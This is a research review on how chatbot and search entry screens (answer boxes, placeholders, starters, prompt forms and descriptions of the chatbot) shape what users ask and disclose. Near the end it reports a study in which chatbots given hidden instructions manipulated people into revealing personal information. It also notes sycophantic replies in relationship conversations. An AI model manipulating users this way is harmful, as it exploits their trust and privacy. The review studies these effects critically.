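Drawing a creature with claws hurts nobody, and the students had no reason to hold back, so the experiments by Marsh and colleagues don't show that an edgy greeting would bring in hostile requests. Part of their evidence is also weak. In their second experiment, students who unscrambled hostile sentences later drew more hostile features, even without seeing any examples. The sentence task came from a 1979 study by Srull and Wyer, and when McCarthy and colleagues (2018) repeated that study in many laboratories, they found an effect close to zero. The result with example creatures doesn't depend on the sentence task, but it came from small groups.

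### Bigger boxes, encouraging text and placeholder text

Other experiments changed the answer box or the text around it. *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2009) describes three web surveys of undergraduates at Washington State University, each with between 1,054 and 1,528 respondents. The researchers counted the words in each answer and the themes, meaning separate points that answered the question. One student's 45-word answer about choosing the university for its people and their school spirit counted as one theme, with the rest as elaboration.

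Doubling the size of the answer box had no significant effect on the length or content of answers from the half of the students who replied first. With the larger box, the later half wrote three to seven more words in all four comparisons, but gave significantly more themes in only two. Smyth and colleagues suggest that late responders were less motivated and so had more room to improve.

Written instructions had a more consistent effect than box size. In one survey, a sentence saying that the box did not limit the length of the answer added 6 to 19 words to the answers of both early and late responders. In another, the researchers told students that a question was very important to understanding the student experience and asked them to take their time. Early responders then wrote an average of 26.6 words about their academic advisers, up from 21.3, but they still gave about two themes and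 described them in more detail.

The encouraging text sometimes brought out new points. On one question in the 2006 survey, late responders who read that the question was important wrote 37.4 words and gave 2.8 themes, compared with 23.0 words and 2.2 themes for those who did not. On a different question with a large answer box, the same sentence had no significant effect on words, themes or elaboration.

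Results on skipped questions conflict. In the 2004 survey, the text asking students to take their time on an important question raised the share who left the answer blank by four to six percentage points. In 2006, text about importance lowered that share by five points among early responders and had no significant effect on late ones. *The Influence of the Answer Box Size on Item Nonresponse* (Zuell, Menold and Koerber, 2015), a randomised web experiment with students, found that motivating text led more people to answer, while large boxes led more people to skip the question, with or without the text. It advised against very large boxes. Smyth and colleagues had found no such increase in skipping with their larger boxes.

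In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Hofelich Mohr, Sell and Lindsay (2015) gave 596 people recruited online two minutes to list uses for a brick or a paper clip, in either one large box or several small ones. People who saw space for five answers listed only around half a use fewer than those who saw space for 10 or 15, and the overall trend barely reached significance. One large box produced wordier entries than several small ones, but the box format made no difference to how many categories of use people thought of, once the researchers had allowed for the number of uses. Meitinger and Kunz (2024), in *Visual Design and Cognition in List-Style Open-Ended Questions in Web Probing*, found more varied themes with several small boxes, so the effect on variety seems to depend on the task.

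It is also unclear who responds most to these cues. Hofelich Mohr and colleagues found several of their effects only in conscientious participants, whereas Smyth and colleagues found in their surveys that box size affected the students who seemed less motivated.

*Using Placeholder Text in Narrative Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys* (Kunz, Quoß and Gummer, 2021) is the only one of these experiments to test placeholder text. The researchers showed members of a German online panel an answer box containing "lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin-like filler that designers use. Long filler led people to write more extensive answers, but they took longer and gave less substantive responses. Short filler brought no benefit. The researchers advised against long placeholders.

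Because the filler text was meaningless, the experiment tested whether a box that looks full suggests that a long answer is expected. It did not test whether a hint such as "Ask about your order" changes what people write about. The result suggests that a long placeholder is a poor way to get better-developed requests from chatbot users.

### From answering a survey to opening a chatbot

Most chatbot users arrive with something of their own to ask, whereas survey respondents answer somebody else's question. Respondents asked about the country's problems may never have ranked them before, so a list can strongly influence their answers. In this respect, they are more like the undecided users in the earlier formula. Suppose a set of starters moved undecided users by about 58 points, as much as Schuman and Scott's list moved their respondents. If one user in ten were undecided and the rest ignored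 the starters, the overall change would be about 6 points.

Even that may be too high, because a careless survey answer has no consequences for the respondent. A chatbot user who clicks a recipe starter without wanting a recipe gets one anyway and still has to ask for what they need. Respondents have also agreed to answer questions and feel some pressure to finish, whereas a chatbot user who sees nothing useful can close the window.

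Some differences work in the other direction. Schuman and Scott's interviewer read the list once, but a chatbot may show the same starters every day. Its users can also learn from the replies that a new kind of request works. The surveys measured one answer at a time, so they couldn't detect the effects of repetition or learning.

Listed options resemble starters more than they resemble placeholder text. Both are ready-made and appear several at a time, and choosing one takes less effort than writing an answer. Users have to turn a placeholder into a request themselves, so it is more like an example in an open question, where the effects were smaller and less consistent. This supports affordance theory's prediction that starters should have more effect than hints. But none of these experiments compared listed options and placeholder text on the same question, so the difference could come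 partly from the topics and the participants.

Box size and encouraging text are likely to affect how much users write. More detail can help a model answer well, so longer messages could be useful even if the topics stay the same. A deployer that tests a bigger box should check whether the extra words add detail or only repeat the request, and how many visitors leave without typing anything.

The evidence is weakest for harmful requests. Survey respondents had no forbidden goal to pursue. Listing an answer had the strongest effect in this research, but it has no direct counterpart in misuse because a deployer would not offer a harmful request as a starter. Listing other topics could in principle reduce harmful requests by drawing curious users towards those topics, but someone determined to get a dangerous answer resembles a survey respondent far less than a bored visitor does. The evidence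 applies better to emotional requests, because a deployer can list one. Schools rose from 1% of answers to 32% when they were listed, partly, it seems, because people already cared about them. Similarly, many people may have had a bad night without ever thinking of telling a chatbot about it.

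## Laboratory experiments on search boxes and chat boxes

Experiments on search boxes and chat boxes resemble the use of an entry screen more closely than surveys do, because people write a request and get a response. They share a limitation with the surveys, though, because the researchers usually told people what to look for or make. If everyone has to find a laptop, a new design can change the length and wording of their requests but hardly the topic. None of the tasks gave anyone a reason to ask for something harmful.

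### A search bar and a chatbot given the same task

The most direct comparison of a search bar with a chat box is in *Starting Conversations with Search Engines* (Papenmeier, Kern, Hienert and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 139 people to imagine that their laptop had broken the day before and to search a website for a new one. Each person saw one of four designs: a small search bar, a big search bar, a question in a speech bubble or a chatbot. About 35 people used each design.

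The researchers counted the product details in each query, such as "i5 processor" or "large screen". First messages to the chatbot contained 2.4 details on average, 84% more than queries typed into the small search bar (about 1.3). The chatbot then asked everyone the same general follow-up question, and the average rose to 4.3.

People also worded their requests differently. With the chatbot, 43% of queries were complete sentences, compared with 18% for the small search bar, 12% for the big one and 11% for the speech bubble. Only 3% of chatbot users typed bare keywords, such as "windows laptop 8gb RAM", while 61% of people with the small search bar and 53% with the big one did.

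The speech bubble seemed to broaden what people mentioned, though it did not get them to write in full sentences. Together, its users named 22 different product attributes, compared with 15 for the small search bar and 20 for first messages to the chatbot. Some attributes, such as the keyboard and ease of use, came up only in the two conversational designs. With so few people in each group, one or two unusual answers could change these totals.

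All four designs had the same placeholder text, "I'm looking for a laptop that...", so the study did not test placeholders. Participants described the text as a strong hint to write naturally, but most people with a search bar still typed keywords, and 52% of all participants mentioned that they weren't used to writing to search engines in natural language. This fits Norman's point that a signifier depends on conventions people already know. A search bar suggests keywords, and the placeholder was apparently not enough to override that. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who now write to chatbots every day may have different habits.

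Every query led to a dummy results page, so participants couldn't learn whether extra detail got them a better answer. The researchers had tried avatars in a pilot with 60 people but left them out of the main experiment, which therefore did not test the effect of a picture.

### Earlier attempts to get longer search queries

Search researchers had been trying to get people to type more since the 1990s. *Query Length in Interactive Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Cool and colleagues, 2003) explains that longer queries got better results in tests without live users, but people using real systems typically typed only two or three words. *Verbosity and Interface Design* (Franzén and Karlgren, 2000) reports an experiment, first run in 1997, in which the apparent length of the query field affected how much people typed.

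Belkin and colleagues got longer queries by changing the label on the search box to ask for an "information problem description" and adding "the more you say, the better the results are likely to be". *Rutgers Interactive Track at TREC 2002*, a report by the same team, describes what was probably the same experiment. Thirty-two volunteers each made eight searches on set topics. Queries averaged 10.9 words with the new label and 4.9 with a label that just said "query". Without very common words, such as "the", the averages were 6.5 and 4.2. More than half of the extra words were therefore common ones, which suggests that people were largely writing sentences instead of keywords.

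Searchers with the new label needed fewer queries per search (2.1 against 2.6), but they didn't find more correct answers. Before people started, an experimenter also showed them how to use the system, typing full sentences for one group and lists of words for the other. That demonstration may explain much of the difference between the groups. Assignment wasn't random either, since the first 16 volunteers got the plain label and the next 16 got the new one.

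To encourage longer queries, Agapie and colleagues tested a search box with a coloured halo that changed as the query grew. *Encouraging Behavior* (Agapie, Golovchinsky and Qvarfordt, 2012) described an exploratory experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. The follow-up, *Leading People to Longer Queries* (2013), reported two experiments there and concluded that the design "may be effective". The halo added about one word on average. Telling people that longer queries would get better results made no difference, according to the summary by Papenmeier and colleagues.

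The promise of better results may have had no effect in either experiment, which would resolve the apparent conflict between that last result and the Rutgers one. The Rutgers label made the same promise, but it also asked the volunteers to describe a problem, and they had just watched somebody write such a description.

The original halo result was intriguing but came only from a laboratory, according to *The Query Halo Effect* (2017), a blog post about the project. Hiemstra, Hauff and Azzopardi (2017), in *Exploring the Query Halo Effect in Site Search*, therefore added the halo to a working website's search box. They ran two experiments over 50 days with 3,506 users, in which the halo changed colour at different rates. In both experiments, query length did not differ significantly between people who saw the halo and people who didn't.

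For a deployer, the live test should count for more than the laboratory result, because the people in the live test were searching for their own reasons. The laboratory result was not necessarily a fluke, though. The halo had worked on complex web searches, whereas someone searching a single website often wants one particular page and can find it with two words. Hiemstra and colleagues thought the effect might depend on the task and the setting. Results from the language model experiments described below may also fail to hold in live use, since most of those experiments used set tasks and paid or volunteer participants.

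### Forms that help people write a prompt

A deployer can go further than a hint or a label and require users to answer questions before the model receives any input. This is meant to close the instruction gap, the difficulty of knowing how to word a request.

Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, tested such a form with 58 volunteers from a graduate robotics course. They randomly assigned 26 students to a structured interface and 32 to ordinary ChatGPT. Students with the structured interface first chose whether they wanted to understand, implement or debug something, then filled in a short form. The software combined their answers into a single prompt. Students used their assigned interface for two lab sessions, and everyone used ordinary ChatGPT in the third.

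In the second session, students with the form sent a higher share of clear, explicit requests for code. They also wrote more of each prompt themselves and pasted less. Neither difference remained in the third session. The form had no detectable effect on how well students did the exercises or how much they learned.

Even the temporary gain is uncertain. The result for clear code requests had a p-value of 0.036, but it was one of at least three similar comparisons in that session, so it would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The gain may have disappeared because students went back to old habits, or because there was little gain in the first place.

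The form also seems to have discouraged some students. In the second session, 46% of those using it (about 12 students) sent three prompts or fewer, compared with 25% of the others (about 8). These groups were small, and the average number of prompts did not differ significantly. When asked what they wanted to use in future, 60% of the students who had used the form chose only ChatGPT and 12% chose only the form. Many said that they were used to ChatGPT or didn't see what the form added.

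Volunteers in a University of Waterloo study were more positive. In *Thinking Inside the Box: Building User Interfaces with Question-Guided Inputs*, Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to build two small web pages with a chatbot, one a catalogue of fantasy creatures and the other a guide to alien planets. For one page, they typed into an ordinary chat box. For the other, they described the project in one to three sentences, then answered questions about who would use the page and when, its tone, its main functions, what should stand out and what to avoid. The software turned their answers into the first prompt.

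The questions made the task about 16 minutes longer on average, but people typed about 24 fewer words when asking the chatbot to revise its work. Eight of the 12 participants preferred the questions, though that split could easily be due to chance. There was no clear difference in how hard they found the two methods or how well the result matched their intentions. Ten said the questions made them think more about what they wanted. Some found ideas in the listed options, while others felt the questions restricted them. Examples in survey questions have similar effects, reminding people of possible answers but also narrowing the answers they give.

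Sixteen minutes is a long time to spend to save 24 words, although the saving could matter more on a long project. The robotics course is the more relevant warning for a general chatbot, because users who find a form tedious can switch to a rival with an empty box. Participants in these experiments could not do that without leaving the study.

### Ready-made prompts

*PromptPilot* (Kim, Eun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people used suggested prompts when the prompts were easy to get and when they were slightly harder to get. The study randomly assigned people who did not use language models every day to one of three versions of a chatbot, and analysed data from 273 of them. The first version had an ordinary text box. The second offered three suggested prompts before every message, first as starters and then as follow-ups. The third had a "Magic Wand" button that wrote suggestions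 only after the user typed some keywords.

When suggestions appeared automatically, they made up 53% of the prompts people sent (656 of 1,232), compared with 23% (292 of 1,250) when people had to supply keywords first using the Magic Wand. People sent a suggestion 90% of the times they used the Magic Wand (292 of 324), so most of the difference came from how rarely they opened it. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, both versions allowed people to use suggestions, but only the automatic one strongly encouraged it.

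These figures are probably higher than they would be in a live product. Participants had to exchange at least three messages on each of three tasks, and the system wrote its suggestions to fit those tasks, so accepting one was an easy way to progress through the study.

Suggestions had little effect on prompt length. Across the tasks, prompts averaged 63.7 words with automatic suggestions, 62.9 with the ordinary box and 53.7 with the Magic Wand, and the difference was significant only when people were planning a surprise party. The quality of the final work differed far more. Raters gave it an average of 7.5 out of 10 with automatic suggestions, 7.4 with the Magic Wand and 4.4 with the ordinary box, though they assessed the work of only 45 participants. Participants were equally satisfied with all three versions, so a deployer that relied on satisfaction scores would have missed the difference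 in quality.

*PromptHelper* (Kim, Teleki and Caverlee, 2026) studied suggestions that people can open during a conversation. Thirty-two people each completed four ten-minute writing tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, two with the suggestions available and two without. They reported exploring more ideas with the suggestions. They also felt better able to express themselves, although this improvement was clear only in academic writing. They did not find the work any more or less demanding.

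Most participants said they edited the suggestions or used them for inspiration instead of copying them. One said the suggestions "made me reconsider a few of my views". Click counts wouldn't measure this influence. But these are self-reports, and the participants knew when the suggestions were switched on. The experiment doesn't establish that their requests covered a wider range.

### Which studies measured topic

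Several of these experiments found that a design changed the length or wording of requests. The best data on whether a design changes what people ask for come from *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026), which followed computer science students through a four-month project. The table lists the task in each experiment and what the researchers recorded about the requests.

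| Experiment | What people had to do | What the researchers recorded about requests |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop search | Look for a laptop | Length, sentence form and product details |
| Rutgers box label | Search for answers on set topics | Length and number of queries |
| Live halo test | Search a website for their own reasons | Length |
| Robotics course | Complete programming exercises | Type of help wanted, clarity and detail |
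| Waterloo study | Build two web pages | Length of revisions |
| PromptPilot | Explore any topic, plan a party and design an app | Length, vocabulary and use of suggestions |
| PromptHelper | Write four short texts | Participants' own accounts |
| Student software project | Build a web application | Stated type of request and length |

Researchers sorted whole requests by type only in the studies of the robotics course and the software project, both of which covered a narrow subject. On the robotics course, the form made no significant difference to the shares of prompts about writing code, explaining concepts or fixing errors. More than 70% of the prompts were about writing code. Brender and colleagues excluded 34 off-task messages, including greetings and jokes, that students sent across the two sessions analysed. A study of entry screens would need to keep such messages, because they come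 from people doing something the designer didn't have in mind.

In the software project, all students had to choose a type of request from a list, or write their own, before starting a conversation. The researchers randomly assigned whole project teams to one of three chatbots. The control version was plain GPT-4. The "context" version added details of the project and the type of request the student had chosen to the model's hidden instructions. The "proactive" version offered follow-up suggestions, improved prompts and advice. The analysis covered 64 students.

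Students in the control group chose "code generation" for 30% of their conversations, compared with 52% in the context group and 44% in the proactive group. The control group also started two-thirds of all conversations labelled as questions about a programming language. These differences are large, but Wittig and colleagues say the reason for them is unclear.

The entry screen is an unlikely explanation. Students in the context group went through the same steps before their first message as the control group, yet they differed from it most in how often they asked for code. Their chatbot differed only in its hidden instructions and therefore in its replies. Students who got usable code may have come back for more, which would be an example of Gaver's sequential affordances. Or the teams may have worked differently, since each group had only seven to nine teams and teammates shared a project.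 Either way, the result shows that someone could easily credit new starters with a change that came from the model's instructions.

The labels were also unreliable. In about a quarter of the 135 conversations the researchers read, the first prompt did not match the type the student had just chosen. Conversations labelled "code generation" often contained questions about the programming language. If a deployer uses clicks on an entry-screen mode button such as "Study" to count the people who are studying, the count could be wrong for the same reason.

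PromptPilot came closest to testing whether starters change the topic of ordinary requests. In one of its three tasks, people could talk about anything that interested them, and 49% of the prompts in the automatic version were suggestions. The paper's examples include questions about trends in the music industry and the health benefits of exercise. Some people probably discussed subjects they wouldn't have thought of, but Kim, Eun and colleagues counted words and unique terms and did not compare topics between the versions.

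An interface can also change the slant of requests on the same topic. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with conversational search based on a language model. People using conversational search asked more one-sided questions that favoured the view they already held, and this bias was stronger when the model expressed the same view. The models were much older than today's, and the two systems differed in their replies as well as their entry boxes. The finding is still a reason to look beyond topic labels, because "Why is nuclear power dangerous?" and "How safe is nuclear power?" would get the same label.

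### Suggestions that people ignore

A study of autocomplete, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, suggests that starters could also affect people who don't click them, in which case counting clicks would not capture their full effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, in which Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on issues such as standardised testing and the death penalty. For some of them, an AI system offered to complete their sentences with phrases that favoured one side.

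Afterwards, people who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who had written without help. In the first experiment, about 30% of those offered suggestions accepted none, but Dolan reports that their opinions moved too. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had AI help found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift.

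The evidence about people who ignored the suggestions is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. Participants were randomly assigned to see suggestions or not, but they chose whether to accept any, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest from the start. Williams-Ceci also says only that mere exposure "may be enough".

The study measured people's opinions after writing, not what they asked a chatbot to do. Autocomplete also interrupts people repeatedly as they write, whereas starters appear before they begin. In the first experiment, a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing, which is closer to how starters work. The list had less effect than autocomplete, so starters may influence people who ignore them less than the autocomplete results suggest. The results apply more directly to chatbots that complete requests as users type them. Kim,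 Teleki and Caverlee show an example of this feature in a screenshot of ChatGPT.

To find out whether starters affect what people ask even when they don't click them, researchers would need to compare everyone who saw starters, whether or not they clicked, with everyone who didn't. Comparing clickers with non-clickers would mostly reveal existing differences between the two groups. PromptPilot had suitable groups, and its chat logs recorded which prompts were suggested by the system and which people wrote themselves, so sorting the messages by topic would have been enough for a first test.

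## Experiments on personal and emotional requests

People searching for a laptop or building a web page have little reason to mention their feelings. Other researchers have asked people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot, varying the topic, the description of the chatbot or what the chatbot revealed first. These experiments are more informative about how people talk once they have started than about whether an entry screen leads them to start.

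### Four weeks of assigned topics

The largest of these experiments followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, report it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned each person to one of three types of conversation and one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice), which made nine groups of about 109 people. The conversations produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

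One group of participants received a personal prompt every day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life" (OpenAI) or "Help me reflect on a treasured memory" (*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*). A second group received non-personal prompts, such as one about whether remote work improves productivity. A third group talked about whatever they liked.

The researchers told people who were assigned a daily prompt to repeat it to the chatbot, after which they could change the subject. In Davis and Chouinard's terms, the experiment demanded a personal opening, whereas a starter on an entry screen would only encourage one. The experiment therefore can't show how many users would talk about their feelings if a chatbot only suggested it.

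People who chose their own topics spent an average of 6.02 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.12 minutes for those given personal prompts and 4.92 for those given non-personal ones. These averages show no sign that personal prompts kept people talking longer. But the researchers had asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and the averages are so close to that minimum that they are weak evidence of how long people would stay by choice.

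Fang and colleagues analysed the messages with automatic classifiers from a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025). These classifiers use a language model to read a conversation and mark signs such as a user sharing a problem or seeking support. OpenAI reported that both the user and the chatbot expressed more emotion in personal conversations than in non-personal ones. People also showed more emotional cues per message in text conversations than in voice conversations.

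The study design created part of the difference between personal and non-personal conversations, because the researchers told people to open the personal ones with a personal request, such as asking for help reflecting on a treasured memory. The same problem affects any measure of self-disclosure (how much people reveal about their lives, thoughts and feelings). A stricter test would exclude the assigned first message and check whether people still wrote more about their feelings once they were free to change the subject.

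Two versions of the paper differ on whether conversation type affected wellbeing. The March 2025 version reported that, compared with open-ended conversations, personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence on the chatbot. It also linked non-personal topics with greater dependence among heavy users. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of conversation type or mode on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The later result should replace the earlier one, which many news reports repeated.

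A regression table in the March text suggests a possible reason for the change. It lists 981 observations, but its other figures fit a dataset of about 4,900 rows, or five for each person. If the analysis treated each person's five rows as five different people, it would have made chance differences look statistically significant. This is only an inference from the table.

The topic may still have an effect despite the new result. Each type of conversation had about 327 participants, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect, and a small effect on each person could still matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

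Fang and colleagues found that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. If heavy use does cause harm, a deployer should worry more about an entry screen that brings people back for hours than about one that prompts a single conversation about gratitude.

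### One sentence about the chatbot's motives

Nearly all deployers describe their chatbot to users. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a one-sentence description matters. Participants read that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, and then talked with it. The chatbot was the same in all three cases.

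In the experiment, 160 people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Another 150 talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules and often turns the user's own words into a question. Afterwards, participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | No motives | Manipulative motives | Caring motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
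| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3: gave effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| GPT-3: want to talk to it again | 3.63 | 3.48 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA: want to talk to it again | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.31 |

With GPT-3, people who read the caring description trusted the chatbot about half a point more than those who read that it had no motives, and those who read the manipulative description trusted it about 0.8 points less. The differences between the three groups were significant for all four of the GPT-3 ratings in the table, but for none of the ELIZA ratings. A caring description apparently can't improve people's ratings of a chatbot that they find repetitive and nonsensical, as participants found ELIZA. Today's models are far better than GPT-3, so a caring description may now be easier to believe. But most people have now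 used a chatbot, and may rely more on their own experience than on the description.

The evidence that the sentence changed how people wrote is much weaker. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used software to score each message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, scores fell by about 0.002 points per message, which would add up to roughly 0.1 over 50 messages. Messages from people who thought it was caring showed no significant trend.

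This analysis grouped people by the motive they reported after the conversation, not by the sentence they had read. A frustrating conversation could have made people both write more negatively and decide that the chatbot was manipulative. The chatbot's messages also became more negative in those conversations, which may have influenced the users. The averages in the supplement imply that the group who thought the chatbot was manipulative had only 16 people. The researchers found no significant difference in conversation length between people who had read different sentences.

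Participants mostly either talked about their own mental health, to test the chatbot or because they wanted to, or questioned the chatbot to find out what it could do. These two kinds of conversation correspond closely to emotional requests and the identity questions that Okada counted. If the caring sentence had moved people from questioning the chatbot to talking about their mental health, that would be direct evidence that a description changes requests. However, the researchers reported the two kinds for the whole sample and did not compare them between the three groups.

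The increase in trust has a possible drawback. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, tended to be more emotionally dependent on it and to have more problematic use. Neither experiment tested whether a caring greeting leads to dependence by raising trust, and people who were already dependent may have trusted the chatbot more. Still, the caring sentence raised trust without improving the chatbot, so a deployer that writes "I'm here for you" at the top of the screen should make sure that the replies deserve that trust.

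### Introducing the chatbot as a person or a computer

If people hold back from discussing their feelings because they fear being judged, they might say more to a machine. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, tested this with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked personal questions. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and made less effort to create a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

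More recent research supports the part of this explanation about judgement. In six studies with a total of 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative evaluation less after receiving support from AI than after receiving it from a human. In the first three studies, this reduced fear improved their wellbeing. But Raveendhran and Foulk measured the fear after the support, and feeling less judged afterwards may not help someone who is still deciding whether to start typing.

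If fear of judgement is the main obstacle, a more human-like entry screen could be counterproductive. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational user interfaces such as chatbots, notes that people may feel more judged when an interface has more social presence, or seems more like another person. A friendly face and a human name might therefore make some users more guarded. A message such as "This is a computer program" could reassure someone who is embarrassed, even though it may sound cold.

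A small recent experiment had the opposite result. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes how 22 adults talked to two chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam", and participants disclosed more to "Sam".

With only 22 participants, this study is weak evidence against Lucas and colleagues. "Sam" also had an ordinary name and a job, while "Chatbot D12" sounded impersonal, so people may have responded to the friendlier name rather than to the belief that they were talking to a human. A third introduction, "Sam, a chatbot", would have helped to separate the two explanations, and it is the only friendly version that a deployer could honestly use.

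The topic of conversation may matter as much as the label. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports an experiment in which 322 people exchanged increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner. The researchers told everyone that the partner was human, but half of the participants were talking to a character generated by Google's PaLM 2 model. Some pairs kept to small talk and others discussed emotional subjects. The AI created a stronger sense of closeness than people did in the emotional conversations, but not in small talk. Since everyone believed that their partner was human, the result doesn't show how an openly labelled chatbot would do. It suggests, though, that an invitation to discuss feelings could lead to a closer attachment than an invitation to chat about hobbies, even if the same model is behind both.

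### A chatbot that confides first

People often share something personal after someone else does. *"I Hear You, I Feel You"* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they also do this with a chatbot. For three weeks, 47 people talked to a chatbot that revealed nothing, a little or a lot about itself. Participants disclosed more deeply when the chatbot disclosed more, and the effect lasted throughout the study. They also enjoyed these conversations more and felt closer to the chatbot.

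Participants may have been reciprocating the chatbot's disclosure, but they could also have used it as an example. Three sentences about a lonely weekend show roughly how long and how personal a reply should be. The students in Smith and colleagues' experiment copied features of the example creatures, and reciprocity can't explain that. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some people a message from an anonymous earlier user instead of the chatbot's own disclosure. If these people disclosed just as much, reciprocity would not be needed to explain the effect. Deployers could then provide an example honestly in a starter, without having the chatbot make up a lonely weekend.

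A more recent study casts some doubt on the need for reciprocity, though it measured closeness, not how much people disclosed. In one experiment in *Can LLMs and humans be friends?* (2025), 53 people talked to a chatbot built on a language model. Gradual self-disclosure made them feel closer to it whether or not its persona disclosed anything in return. Very frequent expressions of empathy sometimes spoiled the illusion of a real conversation. A greeting full of sympathy for a user who has not yet mentioned a problem could easily have the same effect.

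A chatbot that discloses first can also get more accurate answers. In *How Self-Disclosing Chatbots Influence Student Engagement, Assessment Accuracy, and Self-Reflection*, Park, Park and Seo (2025) built two chatbots that asked students about academic stress using the same questionnaire. One shared worries of its own before asking, and the other did not. According to the team's project page, *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, stress scores from the disclosing chatbot came within one point of those from the standard questionnaire 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the other. Students who used the disclosing chatbot also named the causes of their stress more concretely and made more practical plans for coping.

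All three of these chatbots had a whole conversation to encourage disclosure, and Lee and colleagues' chatbot had three weeks, but an entry screen has only a sentence or two. The closest equivalent on an entry screen would be a greeting that mentions a feeling or a starter written in the first person, such as "I had an argument with my sister and can't stop thinking about it". None of the experiments in this section tested either one.

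### Whether more disclosure is good for users

Across these experiments, an invitation or a description changed how emotional the conversations were, how much people trusted the chatbot and how much they revealed. Whether it also affects if people mention a problem to a chatbot at all remains largely untested, because the researchers recruited participants to have the conversation. Emotional engagement is rare in ordinary use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. It is unclear whether a starter such as "Talk through your day" makes it more common.

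If such a starter brings in more emotional requests, the benefit depends partly on what people would have done otherwise. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Talking to the chatbot helped no more than writing the daily sentence.

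Talking to a chatbot about a relationship problem also helped about as much as writing about it. In an experiment described in Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?*, 130 people discussed a problem with a chatbot called Amanda and 128 wrote about theirs. Both groups rated the problem, the relationship and their wellbeing as better immediately afterwards and two weeks later, with no significant differences between the groups. Some of the improvement could have come from time passing, since people probably join such a study when a problem is at its worst.

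These results suggest that a chatbot is a reasonable substitute for a diary but a poor substitute for a friend. An invitation to talk may well benefit someone who would otherwise have told nobody, but it could harm someone who would otherwise have talked to a friend or relative. A deployer can't distinguish these users by counting emotional requests, because both are counted the same way. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, similarly found that some users of companion chatbots gained social confidence while others were at risk of becoming more isolated.

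Loss of privacy is a separate risk, even when the conversation helps. A person who describes an abusive partner may get useful advice about leaving, but the partner may find the conversation on a shared phone. More detail is likely to improve the advice, but it also increases the danger if the wrong person reads the conversation.

Some deployers may want users' personal information for themselves. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI (CAI) Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that anyone can build a chatbot to collect it by writing hidden instructions. In a randomised trial with 502 people, the malicious chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary ones. The most effective instructions took a social approach, and people saw little risk in those conversations. This is worrying because a well-meaning designer would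 also use warmth and reciprocity to help someone open up, so users can't tell from a friendly greeting which kind of deployer they are dealing with.

None of these experiments counted harmful requests, so they provide no evidence that inviting emotional requests leads to more misuse. The more immediate danger is a bad reply to a legitimate request, most seriously when the user is a teenager in crisis. Suppose an invitation brings in extra emotional conversations, a share s of them go badly, each good one brings a benefit b and each bad one does harm c. The invitation does more good than harm only if

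(1 − s) × b > s × c

If every relationship conversation in which Anthropic found sycophancy counted as going badly, s would be 0.25, and the invitation would be worthwhile only if a bad conversation did less than three times as much harm as a good one did good. The same starter may bring in both users who want to complain about a flatmate, for whom that condition seems likely to hold, and users who are deciding whether to go back to a violent partner, for whom it almost certainly doesn't.

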